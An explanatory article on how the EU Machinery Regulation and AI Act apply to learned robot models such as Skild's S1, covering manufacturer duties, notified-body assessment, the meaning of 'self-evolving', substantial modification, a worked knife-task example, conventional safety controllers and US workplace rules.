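Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning the company that makes a machine, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. A factory that builds a machine for its own use also counts. The manufacturer must assess the risks, design the machine to remove or reduce them, and keep the technical documents for ten years. It must also sign a declaration that the machine meets the requirements and attach the CE mark. Importers and distributors must check that the manufacturer has done this.

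Several companies usually contribute to one robot installation. An arm with no tool or specific task is normally "partly completed machinery". The firm that adds the gripper, software and conveyor becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine. If Skild supplies only the software, that firm is responsible for what the software makes the arm do. Skild would be the manufacturer of any complete installation or Fetch robot it sold under its own name. It would also have a manufacturer's duties if it sold software separately as a safety component, because the regulation treats such software as a product in its own right.

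### When does a robot need an outside assessment?

TNW's September article said the regulation "was written around" the case of a model that performs tasks absent from its training data. The recitals, the explanatory notes that the European Union published with the regulation, give this some support, since they show that lawmakers had adaptable robots in mind. They describe a machine that works on defined tasks in structured surroundings yet "can learn to perform new actions", and machines that may soon cope with places like construction sites.

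TNW also wrote that machinery with self-evolving behaviour needs a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products before sale. That goes too far. The regulation requires one only where a system uses machine learning, has self-evolving behaviour and ensures a safety function. Even then, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole robot. (TNW also put the start of the rules sixteen months away, when it was about four.)

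A safety function carries out a protective measure, such as stopping a robot arm when someone walks up to it, so its failure could increase a risk. S1 could hurt someone by swinging an arm the wrong way, but that alone doesn't give it a safety function. Similarly, a circular saw's motor can hurt people, but the guard over the blade performs the safety function.

| What protects people from the robot | Who assesses it |
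|---|---|
| A conventional system, while the learned model only does the work | Usually the manufacturer |
| A learned system without self-evolving behaviour | The manufacturer in some cases; a notified body in others |
| A learned system with self-evolving behaviour | Always a notified body |

The middle row depends on the type of device. Sensors that detect people, for instance, are on a separate list, and their manufacturers can do the assessment themselves only if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

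### Does a new video make behaviour self-evolving?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". On the narrowest reading, the term covers only systems that keep changing their own weights after they enter service, which would exclude S1 because its weights stay fixed while it follows a video. The recitals make this less certain, because they exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions, which describes S1 poorly.

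The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) reads "self-evolving" much more broadly. It argues that the capacity for learned behaviour matters more than when the learning took place, so even a model with fixed weights counts. This fits two of the lawmakers' reasons for wanting outside assessment, opacity and dependence on data, since a fixed network has both. However, Intertek sells assessments, and if every trained model were self-evolving, the word would be redundant, because the regulation already specifies systems "using machine learning approaches".

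A third reading is based on what the machine does. The regulation refers to evolving "behaviour or logic", not weights, and a new video certainly changes S1's behaviour. It is harder to call S1 "self-evolving", because a person chooses and records the new task, much as a programmer gives a conventional robot a new program. LocoFormer, Skild's walking policy, fits the term better because it changes its gait in response to its own recent movements, without human instruction.

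This third reading seems the most sensible, since a worker standing next to a robot has no reason to care whether a change in its behaviour is stored in the weights. Under this reading, a new video would probably not make S1 self-evolving. S1 is harder to classify when it improvises, for example by using a cup when the video showed a watering can.

Official guidance may not settle the question before the rules apply. The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation and in November released four chapters, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which is kept updated by a seller of machine-safety software, reports that the official guide's editors had not yet agreed on the part about AI safety functions.

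### How the EU AI Act fits in

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which would have applied to some machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover areas including risk management, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents.

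EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments under the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, and that much depends on what the Commission writes. Until that is written, manufacturers must still meet the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements. The European Union will let them use standards written for the AI Act as evidence of compliance until there are machinery standards for AI.

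The omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety function, which now covers an AI system only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely for automation or better performance doesn't qualify, even inside a regulated machine. If Skild supplied S1 only to automate tasks, S1 would not be high-risk as a safety component. The test depends heavily on the provider's stated purpose, so a company that advertises its model as a way to keep people safe may find it harder to avoid the high-risk classification.

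### When a factory operator records a new task

An operator who records a video for S1 changes what the robot does without touching its hardware. This makes the factory a manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's duties, only if the change is a "substantial modification". Four conditions must hold:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service.
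2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Most new videos would not meet these conditions. A robot that sorts plastic bottles and then learns to sort plastic cups creates no new hazard, so the factory can keep using it.

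The second condition is awkward for a robot whose main attraction is learning new tasks. Its manufacturer foresees new tasks in general, but has to set limits to assess the risks, for example by allowing only blunt objects under two kilograms inside a marked area. If the robot also counts as self-evolving, its control system must keep it from acting beyond its "defined task and movement space". Any task a person can show on video is too broad a category to count as a defined task, so the manufacturer would have to give up some of the flexibility that Skild advertises.

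Besides stating these limits in the manual, the manufacturer must design for misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour, such as an operator recording a forbidden task. The regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent operators from changing a machine's settings or rules where this could create a hazard. If a video counts as such a change, the robot needs either a check on the videos it accepts or protection that works whatever the video shows.

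Checking the videos might not be enough for S1, because it can substitute one object for another. If a video shows someone tearing open a bag by hand, and there is a knife on the robot's table, the robot could use the knife.

### A worked example: a task with a blade

A two-armed robot with a certified emergency stop and a certified force limit might pack plastic parts next to human workers, with no fence. An operator could then leave a knife on the table and show the robot a video of someone cutting open bags.

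The original risk assessment covered blunt grippers, plastic parts and people within reach. The main hazards were a knock from an arm and a finger caught against the table, and the force limit kept both from causing serious injury. After the video, the hardware and the model's weights are the same, the emergency stop works and the limit still holds. But the limit no longer protects people well, because a cut depends on pressure:

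pressure = force / contact area

If the limit is 100 newtons and a rounded gripper touches someone over 200 square millimetres, the pressure is 0.5 newtons per square millimetre. A knife edge 0.01 millimetres thick might touch the skin along 20 millimetres, an area of 0.2 square millimetres. The same force then produces 500 newtons per square millimetre, a thousand times as much.

The emergency stop doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to press it and a cut takes a fraction of a second. The regulation allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards. The robot might also drop the knife when it stops, depending on how its grippers work.

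The task therefore needs new protection. The factory could install a fence whose gate stops the robot when opened, or a scanner that stops the robot before anyone comes within reach. Either would have to send signals to the robot's safety controller, which would require changing the controller. If the robot's maker did not plan for blades, all four conditions are met and the factory becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot.

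The factory must then carry out a new risk assessment, fit the protection, prepare the documents and sign a new declaration before the robot runs the task. It could normally do this without a notified body if it used a fence or a ready-made scanner with no learning software. If Skild's engineers set up the task for the customer, these duties might fall on Skild.

The result would be different if the maker had already assessed cutting tasks and told customers to run them only behind such a gate. The factory would then only have to follow the instructions. If the manual prohibited blades, the factory would be responsible for ignoring the ban, but the authorities could still ask why the maker, which evidently knew about this misuse, had let the robot accept it.

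If the robot already worked inside a suitable fence, the knife might require no change to the safety system, so the fourth condition would not be met. In that case the factory would not become a manufacturer, but separate EU rules on work equipment would still require it to protect its workers.

### A conventional safety system around the learned model

Engineers usually avoid having to prove that a learned model is safe. They let the model direct the robot's movements and use a separate safety controller to monitor its position, speed and force. The controller follows fixed rules and stops the motors if the model commands a movement that breaks one.

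For example, engineers can calculate how far away a scanner must detect a person to stop a robot in time, without knowing anything about the model. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops. The arm, moving at one metre a second, covers about 0.3 metres if it brakes evenly. The scanner must therefore trigger the stop when the person is at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for measurement errors.

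The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, is built around this kind of protection. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool and the surroundings. The 2025 revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, including force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. It also treats working safely beside people as a property of the application, not of the robot. The arm in the blade example may be suitable for packing parts next to a worker but unsuitable for cutting bags there.

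Safety functions also have to be far more reliable than the robot's work. A common target in robotics is less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Skild's 98.9% accuracy in Houston could mean about one failed cycle per shift. Most such failures would harm nobody, but engineers don't want people's safety to depend on a model with that error rate.

Following ISO 10218 may not be enough to comply with the new regulation. A manufacturer that follows a standard listed by the EU is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a review of about 670 existing standards and plans to add restrictions where those standards don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. Until suitable standards exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers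 to base risk assessments on current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology.

A conventional safety system can measure how fast a gripper is moving, but it normally can't tell whether the gripper holds a sponge or a knife. The simplest remedies are to keep dangerous objects out of reach or to fence off the robot. A camera system that recognises knives and stops the arm would allow the robot more freedom, but it would be a learned system with a safety function. If it also counted as self-evolving, it would need assessment by a notified body.

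In its July 2025 press release, Skild AI gave a different reason for confidence, describing its software as safe around people because its models are "trained to apply low forces". Such training makes hard contact less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum force in situations not covered in training. It also wouldn't help much if the robot were holding a knife, which can cut at low force.

The press release doesn't mention a separate safety system, though Skild may well have relied on the ones built into the robots. In Europe, the legal requirements depend on which system protects people. If a manufacturer relies on the model's gentleness, the model performs a safety function, and whether a notified body must assess it depends on what "self-evolving" means. If a separate force limit protects people, the manufacturer can treat the model's gentleness as an extra and can usually assess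 the robot without a notified body.

### Workplace rules in the United States

American law puts more of the burden on the employer. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no specific standard for robots, so it relies on general rules that require employers to guard dangerous machinery and keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, and the United States has no general equivalent of the CE mark. In the blade example, an American factory would still have to protect its workers from the knife, but it wouldn't have to certify the robot again as its manufacturer.
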